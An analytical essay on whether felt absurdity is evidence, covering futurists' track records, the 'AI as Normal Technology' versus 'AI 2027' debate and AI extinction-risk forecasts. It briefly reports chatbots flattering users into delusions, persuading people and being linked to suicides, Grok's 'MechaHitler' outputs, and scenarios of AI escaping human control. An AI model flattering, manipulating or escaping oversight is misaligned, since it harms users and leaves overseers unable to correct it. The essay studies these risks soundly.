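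All three percentages are below about 15%, the point at which someone who gives "absurd" claims a 1% chance would do no better than someone who always says 50%. Felt absurdity was probably a better guide than these figures suggest, because the lists also contain dull predictions, and Luu notes that Kurzweil's successes were mostly among those. He correctly predicted, for example, that no great economic collapse would end growth and that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. If the dull predictions came true more often than the bold ones, strangeness was a sign of falsehood. But Luu didn't sort the predictions into strange and ordinary, and nobody asked readers at the time which ones they found absurd.

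The economist Bryan Caplan comes closer to a direct test, since he makes money from other people's unrealistic opinions. He reports winning all 23 of his bets that have come due, most of them at even odds. The chance of winning 23 coin flips in a row is about 1 in 8 million (own arithmetic). The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Luu quotes, thinks Caplan's skill lies in choosing which bets to take. Caplan also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. Luu points out that Caplan's strategy can never predict a big change until it is nearly certain.

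Other forecasting records count against trusting the feeling of absurdity. Luu rates internal memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s as far more accurate than the futurists' books, though the executives also predicted large changes, such as the web browser becoming a more important platform than any operating system. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about his own industry, and about half were right. Luu attributes these successes to detailed knowledge of the subject, and the futurists' failures to superficial understanding and a habit of applying one big idea to everything. But Luu's collection also includes Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who had access to much the same kind of information as Gates and later wrongly said there was "no chance" the iPhone would get any significant market share.

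Luu picked Yegge, Caplan and the Microsoft executives from memory because he knew they had done well, so these examples can't show how often knowledgeable people succeed. He also graded the futurists strictly. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive, judged them less harshly in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He called past futurists collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless", and said that there is no clear benchmark for telling a fine record from a bad one.

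Part of the disagreement comes from how the predictions are scored. Volunteers had rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true". But when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as true, and 32 as clearly false. Karnofsky also relied on a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in which he set aside the near misses. Luu says near misses should count as misses, though he accepts that these three writers did significantly better than the futurists he graded.

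Near misses matter a good deal when assessing felt absurdity, because the feeling doesn't distinguish "not by that date" from "never". Kurzweil expected people to talk to each other across languages through translating telephones in the early 2000s. Luu marks this wrong, and writes in 2022 that the technology could help a tourist get around but otherwise worked badly. Strict grading counts this as a success for the sceptic, but the sceptic deserves the credit only if they meant that it wouldn't happen by 2010. Someone who called the idea absurd and meant "never" was already partly wrong by 2022.

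Luu also quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of expert predictions about politics and economics fell towards chance about five years ahead. Tetlock made an exception for what is "excruciatingly obvious", and much of what people dismiss as absurd is obviously false in this way. A feeling of absurdity may therefore be quite reliable when the claim is that a country will abolish money next year, but nearly useless for predicting which of several odd-sounding technologies people will be using in thirty years.

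### Using the feeling as a prior

These records support giving the feeling some weight, but only where it has a history of being right. A structural engineer who finds a bridge design ridiculous has seen many designs and learned what became of them. Most people have no such experience with claims about the distant future or unfamiliar branches of physics. The experience must also cover the conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold. Deming mentions a man who has lived all his life in the tropics and hears that water can turn solid. He has seen water stay liquid thousands of times, and Laplace's formula would make ice very improbable. But he made all his observations in the heat, so although they are excellent evidence about water at home, they are almost no evidence about water in Norway.

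People should also count the feeling only once, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a study supports a claim that deserves prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and studies of this kind detect 80% of real effects and report an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. The likelihood ratio is 16, so the odds become 16 to 1,000, or a probability of about 1.6%, and the positive result is 98% likely to be a false alarm (own arithmetic). A reader may reason that the study is probably wrong, that a wrong study proves nothing, and that the odds should go back to 1 to 1,000. But they concluded that the study was probably wrong only because the claim had such a low prior, so going back to that prior counts it twice.

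The scientists in Koehler's study may have made this mistake when they rated studies as worse because of their results. Under Jaynes's formula, a surprising result can raise the suspicion of error, so it can be reasonable to mark a study down for its result. But weighing that lowered evidence against the same low prior counts the strangeness twice. One way to avoid this is to judge the method before looking at the result, and to account for the strangeness of the conclusion only in the prior.

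Base rates can also be counted twice. If someone already knows that about 1% of patent applications for new engines describe something that works, their feeling that a particular engine is absurd should bring their estimate for it below 1% only if the feeling reflects something about this engine that most of the others lack. Otherwise they are counting the base rate again. Other people's disbelief can be double-counted too. If ten colleagues laugh at an idea because they all had the same training, their laughter is little more evidence against it than one colleague's would be.

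The last requirement is that evidence must be able to outweigh the feeling, so the prior can't be zero or so low that no obtainable evidence could shift it. Anyone who finds a claim absurd should be able to say roughly what would change their mind. More evidence of the same kind soon stops helping because it doesn't reduce the suspicion of error, so Jaynes's formula suggests asking for evidence that would be hard to get by mistake or by cheating. For a claim of telepathy, that might be a series of trials run by people who expect them to fail. In 1790, Stütz could have asked for a fall of stones that many strangers saw and that chemists could compare with ordinary rock, which happened thirteen years later.

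## AI as a normal technology: familiar framing or argued position

Sounding ordinary can make a claim seem more credible than it deserves, just as sounding absurd can make it seem less credible. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, takes a position on AI that is meant to sound ordinary. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, not as a new species that may outgrow its makers.

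Two weeks earlier, five authors had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly become superhuman and may discard humanity. One of them was Scott Alexander, the blogger who mocked Neom. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes how the journalist Ezra Klein presented the two papers as rival visions of the next few years. Many commentators have compared them since.

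### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. It predicts that AI's economic and social effects will unfold over decades. It recommends that governments treat AI like other powerful technologies, since keeping control of it doesn't require drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. The paper calls this the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

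The prediction rests on a chain of stages between a new capability and its effects on society. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it, and what slows it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
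| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | A capable system may not be reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The stages also feed back into one another, because developers learn how to improve a product by watching people use it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two systems to show how much time this takes. AlphaZero needed three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human in history. Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop, because engineers had to evaluate each step in field trials.

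In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to correct readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They pointed out that chatbots had already had social effects that surprised most observers, such as delusions that flattering chatbots seemed to encourage, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work. He notes that the internet already does, and that predicting this in its early days "would have sounded crazy".

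The guide also gives a shorter version of the thesis, in which a long causal chain separates a new capability from its effects on society, and benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. People therefore have many chances to shape the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor found that many readers already believed this, so the thesis seemed almost tautological to them. The two writers consider it a very weak claim, and remark that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

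The short version is weak, but their essay also makes much stronger claims: that the effects will take decades, that superintelligence as people usually conceive it is an incoherent idea, and that people can control advanced AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. Someone who accepts the weak claim may feel they have agreed to all of these. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of the causal chain, thinks slow economic effects 75% likely if the chain is right, and thinks adequate control 70% likely if both are. The probability that all three hold is then about 50% (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

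### Why the view might seem truer than it is

According to the fluency hypothesis, people find the normal technology view convincing because it is easy to process. Everybody knows that electricity changed the world and that people remained in charge of it, and most adults have watched the internet spread. Adding AI to this list requires almost no new ideas. To follow the rival view, the reader has to imagine recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and then what follows from it. If people mistake ease of understanding for truth, they will favour the comparison with electricity before anyone has shown that it fits. Ease of understanding affects judged truth more than clear print does.

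The AI as Normal Technology guide reports some of the best evidence for the fluency hypothesis. It describes conversations held after the essay appeared with many people in charge of AI strategy in various industries. They had already been thinking along the same lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The guide says the essay gave them a framework that "backed up their intuitions as well as their observations in the trenches". The hypothesis predicts the part about intuitions but not the part about observations, because someone who has spent two years trying to get a company to use AI has learned something about diffusion. People who thought the essay was wrong were also less likely to seek out such conversations.

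The reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is harder to explain as a response to evidence. Interest in the essay surged afterwards, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some readers shifted towards their view because the new model had disappointed them. They call this strange. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so their view doesn't depend on whether a new model is weak or a breakthrough.

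They are right about their own prediction, but the release could still be relevant to someone choosing between two views. Suppose a reader gives the normal technology view and the *AI 2027* view 50% each, and thinks a disappointing release is 60% likely under the first and 40% likely under the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the reader should move to 60% on the normal technology view (own arithmetic). The true ratio is probably closer to 1, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sometimes presented GPT-5 as an improvement in usability rather than a leap in capability. A large swing in opinion on such weak evidence suggests that many people weren't firmly committed to their previous view, but it doesn't show that they found the new one easy to process. A surge of interest in a view also isn't the same as a rise in belief.

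The word "normal" may also make the position sound familiar, apart from any argument for it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted one that made the contrast with superintelligence plain. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, the author objects that the label doesn't suit the content, citing an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. Many people who find the title soothing would find that future strange, so their agreement with the title is weak evidence that they accept the argument.

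Experiments on repetition suggest that familiarity at most doubles the odds people give to a claim. Someone whose evidence supported a 33% probability for the normal technology view might therefore give it as much as 50% (own arithmetic). That difference matters a good deal in this dispute, where informed people give answers in the middle of the scale.

### Evidence apart from the wording

Parts of the view are less intuitive and harder to believe than what its opponents claim. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people may not be adopting technology any faster than they used to, and they expect some readers to find this obviously wrong, since a digital product can reach billions of devices at once. They also concede that the arrival of AI feels like a tsunami in a way that the personal computer and the internet never did.

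At first they dismissed the feeling as a cognitive bias that always makes the change people are living through seem bigger than those they have already adapted to. They later decided that this was mostly a mistake. When home internet access arrived in the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to it. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to. The feeling had a real cause, though not the one people assumed. Explaining the essay's popularity by processing fluency could be the same error in the other direction.

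Most of the case for slow diffusion consists of figures that don't depend on whether anyone finds electricity a natural comparison. The Knight Institute essay cites a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study found that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, raising productivity by 10% would require people to use AI for 40% of all working hours (own arithmetic).

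Factory owners also gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Errors like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

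Narayanan and Kapoor reported in September 2025 that, almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. They were enthusiastic users themselves and found the number depressing. Radiology is another favourite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides include a projection that the profession will grow for decades.

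All of this evidence could be sound and the comparison with electricity could still be wrong. The comparison depends on a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate the prior probability. Narayanan and Kapoor name electricity, computers and the internet as technologies whose effects took several decades. Given three cases and no exceptions, Laplace's formula puts the chance that the next case will be an exception at 1 in 5 (own arithmetic). So even if AI belongs in this class, the historical record supports the prediction of slow effects at only about 80%. Three cases can't justify more confidence than that without further evidence, such as the figures on working hours.

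### The reply from AI 2027

The substantive reply came in 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Alexander and his colleagues. They dispute the evidence for the normal technology view, starting with the choice of whom to observe, and make almost no use of the idea that the view is merely comfortable.

Hospitals and courts are among the most cautious institutions, and Alexander's group thinks the least cautious will determine how fast AI spreads. Their example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 it started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly, and afterwards millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. Doctors also started using AI without waiting for their hospitals. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another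 in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

The guide published that September responds to figures like this one. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two camps are partly citing surveys that asked different questions. If a survey asks only whether doctors use AI, a doctor who uses ChatGPT once a month and one who consults it about every patient can both answer "yes".

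The deeper disagreement is about whether such figures matter at all. In *AI 2027*, the important users are the AI companies themselves, the government and the armed forces. AI companies could use their own models to speed up their research without any hospital changing its procedures. They face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. Alexander's group expects the resulting systems to be able to remove the remaining obstacles, for example by helping to cut red tape. On this account, AI could change hospitals slowly over a decade while changing other parts of society very quickly.

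Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. They wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but added in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying he doesn't expect even recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual patterns. The two positions thus differ on the factual question of how much of the delay between a capability and its effects comes from obstacles that a more capable system could overcome.

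The two sides explain the slow development of self-driving cars differently. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades it took to safety, since no company could let a car learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It argues that development was slow because the cars needed far more experience than a person does, and that future systems may need less. That is a good objection to treating two decades as a fixed minimum, but it leaves open how long it takes to convince regulators and passengers that the car has learned to drive.

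Alexander's group also compares the argument from history with a mistake people made about Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases, from "base-raters", who observed that the world rarely changes quickly and thought the worst scenarios unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The base-raters were wrong. Cowen had noted that their approach often does better than that of experts, so one failure doesn't discredit it. But the failure shows the weakness of a prior based on resemblance to the past, because people couldn't tell from the base rate alone that Covid-19 was an exception.

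### Catastrophe is familiar too

An explanation based on fluency has to show why fluency favours one side. Stories about machines that turn on their makers are much older than the present debate, and films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have shown them to audiences around the world. Someone who has read nothing about electrification can still picture a computer that refuses to open a door. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, and few possible futures are as easy to imagine as machines turning on their makers.

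The news probably adds to the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the superintelligence worldview dominated the discussion of AI, and Prospect called their paper important but much less hyped than the warnings of people like Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Their paper then received a lot of attention, including three long discussions in the New York Times within a month. Several of these articles compared it with *AI 2027*, so readers became familiar with both at once.

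Like the normal technology camp, the AI Futures Project uses comparisons that are easy to grasp. It likens defending against a superintelligent adversary to defending against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, against which a good password is no help. It also argues that assuming forecasters have reached their limit is like seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Like the comparison with electricity, these make a difficult idea easy to take in, and each needs separate evidence that the resemblance holds.

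Films may also have the opposite effect. A warning that resembles the plot of *The Terminator* is easy to understand, but some people will reject it because of that resemblance. They know the story is invented, and repeating a claim can make people believe it less if something marks it as false. Whether films help or harm the case for taking AI catastrophe seriously is thus an open question.

In 2026 the blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, offered a simpler explanation of the essay's popularity. She thinks it remains popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. Wishful thinking and fluency are easy to confuse here, because a future that resembles the past is both pleasant and easy to imagine. The two differ for people who hope for something else, such as someone who expects superintelligence to cure their disease. That person would wish the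 normal technology view false, even if they found it easy to imagine.

The view is also less reassuring than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They say the downsides will probably resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality, and they expect institutions to struggle to adapt. The blogger herself spends nearly all of her essay on the arguments rather than on people's motives.

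### How the predictions are doing

In the spring of 2026, the evidence favoured the economic part of the view. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their argument about the labour market because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Such totals can hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for their first job.

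These figures are only weak evidence for the normal technology view. Alexander's group wrote in 2025 that the self-improvement loop would begin in 2 to 10 years, so they too expected a fairly ordinary economy in early 2026. Suppose someone who shared their view gave a 10% chance that AI would be visible in the growth figures by then. Ordinary figures would multiply the odds of the normal technology view by only about 1.1 (1/0.9), raising a probability of 50% to about 53% (own arithmetic). The same figures in 2035 would be far stronger evidence.

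Thompson rejected the other half of the view. He thinks the risks of misuse in cyberattacks and biology are unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion offers no protection here, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much society invests in withstanding attacks. Thompson's partial agreement is slight evidence against the fluency hypothesis, because if the word "normal" had persuaded him, it should have done so on both points.

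The Knight Institute essay makes two further predictions that are easier to check. It says that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Its argument is that these tasks contain a great deal of irreducible error and that people are already near the limit.

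The usual measure of forecasts makes this precise. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the probability of an event, given the available information, is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the error that no forecaster can remove. For an event with a probability of 70%, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% will average 0.25 (own arithmetic). Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second term is already small for good teams, so a better forecaster could gain very little.

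Alexander's group replies that each supposed human limit has given way to a higher one, from television pundits to exceptional individuals called superforecasters, and then to teams of superforecasters. This could continue under the formula, because q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better information split those 70% events evenly into events with a 95% probability and events with a 45% probability. The irreducible part would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15 (own arithmetic). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limit moves as data improve, but they expect human teams to use the new data and tools too, so that AI raises the performance of both sides.

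By 2026, oliviahelens reports, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute showed that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters. If they kept improving at the recent rate, they would catch up with superforecasters by the middle of 2027. She considers the prediction close to falsified, but the models should catch up even if people are already near the limit. Later results will be more informative, because the models' improvement should flatten out at about the superforecasters' score if the limit is real and continue past it if it isn't.

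She has a stronger point about the comparison itself. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. That is nearly true by definition if every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. A fairer test is whether the people still add anything. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer would beat the strongest chess computer, but by about 2013 the person no longer contributed anything. To run the same test in forecasting, a trained team could revise a model's forecasts to see whether the revised ones score better than the originals.

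On persuasion, she cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. This is evidence against the idea that people are near the limit of persuasiveness. It doesn't test the prediction as written, because people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to a test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. By the same reasoning, a system that raised more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't refute them either. She also mentions suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. These cases come much closer to action against one's own interest, but they lack any comparison with what a human persuader would have done, and no one could ethically run an experiment to provide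 one.

The restriction to self-interest is reasonable, since the worry is that AI might talk people into dangerous acts. But it also means that almost none of the evidence researchers can collect bears on the prediction. A prediction about whether people would give up something they had said they wanted to keep, such as money they had earned, would be easier to test.

### Measuring what familiarity adds

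None of this evidence measures how much of anyone's belief comes from familiarity. Repeating each framing to participants and testing whether they believed it more would probably not reveal this, because most people have already heard both framings many times. On the logarithmic curve that Hassan and Barber fitted to repeated trivia, someone who has heard a statement 50 times gains only about one thirty-sixth as much belief from the next hearing as from the first (own arithmetic). The experiment could therefore find no effect even if familiarity had already contributed a great deal.

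A better test would start with comparisons that few people have heard and make them familiar in the laboratory. The shipping container could stand for the normal technology view, since it transformed trade only after ports and transport companies had reorganised around it. An animal that is introduced to an island and spreads beyond anyone's control could stand for the rival view. Over a week, half the participants would see one of these comparisons several times in an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting sentences are. Everyone would then read a short passage using one of the comparisons and say whether they accept its conclusion and how probable they think it is. The passages would be equally long and contain no data.

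Another group should see neither comparison and judge only the conclusions, "AI will change the economy slowly and people will stay in control of it" and "AI will soon escape the control of the people who build it". Their answers would be a baseline for testing whether the familiar comparison raises belief, the unfamiliar one lowers it, or both.

Researchers should compare the gains on Aktepe and Heck's inner scale rather than in raw percentages. Suppose that, when the comparisons are new to them, 50% of people accept the conclusion about slow change and 10% accept the one about escape. A shift of 0.2 on the inner scale then adds 8 points to the first figure and 4 to the second (own arithmetic). If each person judged only one passage, the experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects of familiarity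 (own arithmetic).

If the two effects were equal, fluency could favour the normal technology view only among people who had heard more of it than of its rival. Researchers could ask participants how much they have heard of each view and which films they have seen. They could also ask how much each person would welcome either future, to see whether belief is more closely related to hope than to familiarity.

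Another group should read evidence instead of repeated sentences, such as the figures on working hours or the results of the forecasting tests, written in the same plain style. The other groups' shifts could then be compared with this group's. If reading a sentence about shipping containers three times moved people as far as the figures did, anyone who finds the normal technology view obvious would have reason to distrust that impression. The same would apply to believers in the rival view if the sentence about the island animal had as large an effect.

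## Absurdity as an objection to forecasts of advanced AI

Many people dismiss warnings that machines might kill everyone because they assume that anything that sounds like this must be very unlikely. They do so before they even compare AI with electricity. People react in much the same way to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as industrialisation did. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of machines killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as Harford reports in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

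### How low the record of failed dooms puts the odds

The objection can rest on the record of past predictions rather than on a feeling of absurdity. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and most of the sudden transformations that futurists promised didn't arrive on time. A new forecast of either kind should therefore start from a low probability.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) argued that nobody has built an AI as capable as a person, a technology that could kill everyone, or a cheap and easily copied technology that has killed over a million people, so anyone who predicts such things has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another reader added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the argument for AI risk had failed to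 persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that the published probabilities are not based on any validated method.

Laplace's formula for the chance of a first exception gives a rough idea of how low the starting probability should be. After a hundred failed predictions of doom, the next would have about a 1% chance of being right, and after a thousand, about 0.1%. Reaching one in a million from the record alone would take about a million failures, all comparable to the present case (own arithmetic). The formula favors such predictions, since it starts them at 50% before anyone has observed a case. Still, the record is much better evidence that they are unlikely than that they are practically impossible.

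Calling a forecast absurd doesn't imply a particular probability either. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, those who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages, according to a comment on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that he expected practised forecasters to be less prone to it, but nobody had tested them. Someone who finds extinction absurd may choose a number that looks small on the scale in front of them.

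People will always find that every past prediction of human extinction has failed, because nobody would be left to count one that came true. The record can include disasters that leave survivors, such as the Black Death, which probably killed more than a tenth of humanity in the fourteenth century.

A poor record of predicting doom is also better evidence about the forecasters than about the danger. If people predict doom equally often whether or not a disaster is coming, their predictions have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener should ignore them. That leaves the listener with whatever the other evidence supports, and in the case of AI, people disagree about that evidence.

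### Which past cases count

The institute's study shows how much depends on the choice of past cases. In the spring of 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts), and 11 specialists who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. These are the median answers:

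| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

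The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived. On most continents, for example, many large mammals died out after people arrived.

Neither comparison fits well. Nobody designed the first human hunters or could switch them off, whereas companies build AI systems and choose what to train them for. The slow pace of past change, on the other hand, comes from a time when people did all the research themselves, and it could be one of the surface regularities that Yudkowsky warned do not last. A reader who can't tell which comparison is right can give each of them some weight:

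risk = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Here w is the reader's confidence that the slow-change comparison is the right one, a is the risk if it is, and b is the risk if the species comparison is right. With a at 0.1% and b at 20%, which are close to the two groups' answers, the results are (own arithmetic):

| Confidence in the slow-change comparison | Risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.3% |
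| 99.9% | 0.12% |

Someone who arrives at the sceptics' 0.12% in this way must be 99.9% sure that they have chosen the right comparison, which is a lot of confidence when informed people dispute that choice. A sceptic can avoid the problem by arguing that the species comparison, even if it is the right one, implies a risk far below 20%. They would then be making a case about AI rather than relying mainly on the record of failed prophecies.

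### If every view is strange

Karnofsky responds to the objection differently. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), he argues that advanced AI could set off an explosion of productivity this century, after which people or their digital descendants could begin to settle the galaxy. We would then be living at the very start of the short period in which an almost lifeless galaxy becomes populated. He admits that he was sceptical for years because this seemed suspicious.

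Karnofsky then argues that the alternatives to his view are strange too. A "conservative" might agree that people will settle the galaxy but think it will take 100,000 years. On a timeline of the galaxy's whole history, Karnofsky says, the difference between that view and his own "isn't even a pixel". A "skeptic" might think it will never happen, because such travel is impossible, because nobody will want to go, or because humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky thinks these and similar possibilities add up to more than 50%, but he would find it very odd to call them overwhelmingly likely. Because settling the galaxy seems feasible and yet the galaxy looks empty, he concludes that our situation is strange whatever happens next, which would mean that strangeness is no reason to prefer one view over another.

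Karnofsky uses "wild" in two ways, though. His own view and the conservative's are wild because they describe an extraordinary future. The sceptic's view describes a fairly ordinary future, and Karnofsky calls it wild because being sure of it would take extreme confidence. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that people will never settle the galaxy holds a view that is wild in neither sense. Our position as early, and possibly the only, inhabitants of the galaxy is still strange, but that is a fact about the past that all sides accept.

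The argument also has almost no bearing on the next ten years. Karnofsky's timeline covers about 15 billion years, so on a chart 1,500 pixels wide each pixel stands for 10 million years. A hundred thousand years takes up a hundredth of a pixel, and a decade takes up a millionth (own arithmetic). Readers can't distinguish this century from the next thousand centuries on such a chart, so it can't help them decide whether transformative AI will arrive by 2036.

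Suppose someone accepts Karnofsky's conclusion and is certain that the great change will come within 100,000 years. If they spread the probability evenly over those years, the next ten years get 0.01%. If they instead give equal probability to each tenfold stretch (1 to 10 years from now, 10 to 100, and so on), the next ten years get 20% (own arithmetic). The long-run argument is no reason to prefer one spread over the other. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he treats the timing as a separate claim. He says people are used to steady growth, but growth has accelerated over much of history and could accelerate again if machines could copy what people do to move the economy forward. This argument about economics and technology needs its own evidence.

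The sceptics in the institute's study had in effect already accepted the long-run point, since they gave AI a 30% chance of doing humanity severe harm within a thousand years. Severe harm included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. Many of the sceptics thought that even their own estimates of existential risk were worryingly high. They disagreed with the concerned group mostly about when the harm might happen.

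### Evidence one expects to see

A different argument does apply to the next few years. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about people who become more worried each time a new AI system impresses them. He argued that anyone who can foresee this happening to them should usually be more worried now. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one.

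In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance of seeing evidence that would move them to 50% must already assign the scenario a probability of at least 10%, however unreal it feels to them today. That possibility alone contributes 0.2 × 50%, or 10%, even if they would drop to zero in every other case. If they would drop only to 5%, they must already be at 14% (own arithmetic).

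By the same reasoning, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will ever rise *x*-fold. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Thorstad should have thought it at most 0.01% likely that he would ever see evidence that raised his estimate above 0.2%. Carlsmith also considers a person who stays below one in a thousand only because no leading scientific journal has published the argument. If they think such a paper is 10% likely to appear, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, they should already be above one in a thousand.

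Carlsmith's own forecast failed this test. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would have built the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if faced with such systems. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

People can reasonably expect their worry to grow, within limits. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead and thinks that 10% of such waterfalls are deadly, so they put their risk at 8%. If a sign that would have announced "no waterfall" fails to appear, their estimate rises to 10%, and they could have predicted this rise. The sceptics' figures allow a smaller one. If they are 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100 and put the risk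 at 0.12%, then becoming certain that it will arrive should raise their estimate only to about 0.13% (own arithmetic, treating the group's medians as one person's beliefs). An early arrival would justify a larger rise, because it would leave more years for something to go wrong. But a sceptic who expects to be seriously alarmed when powerful AI arrives has set their current estimate too low.

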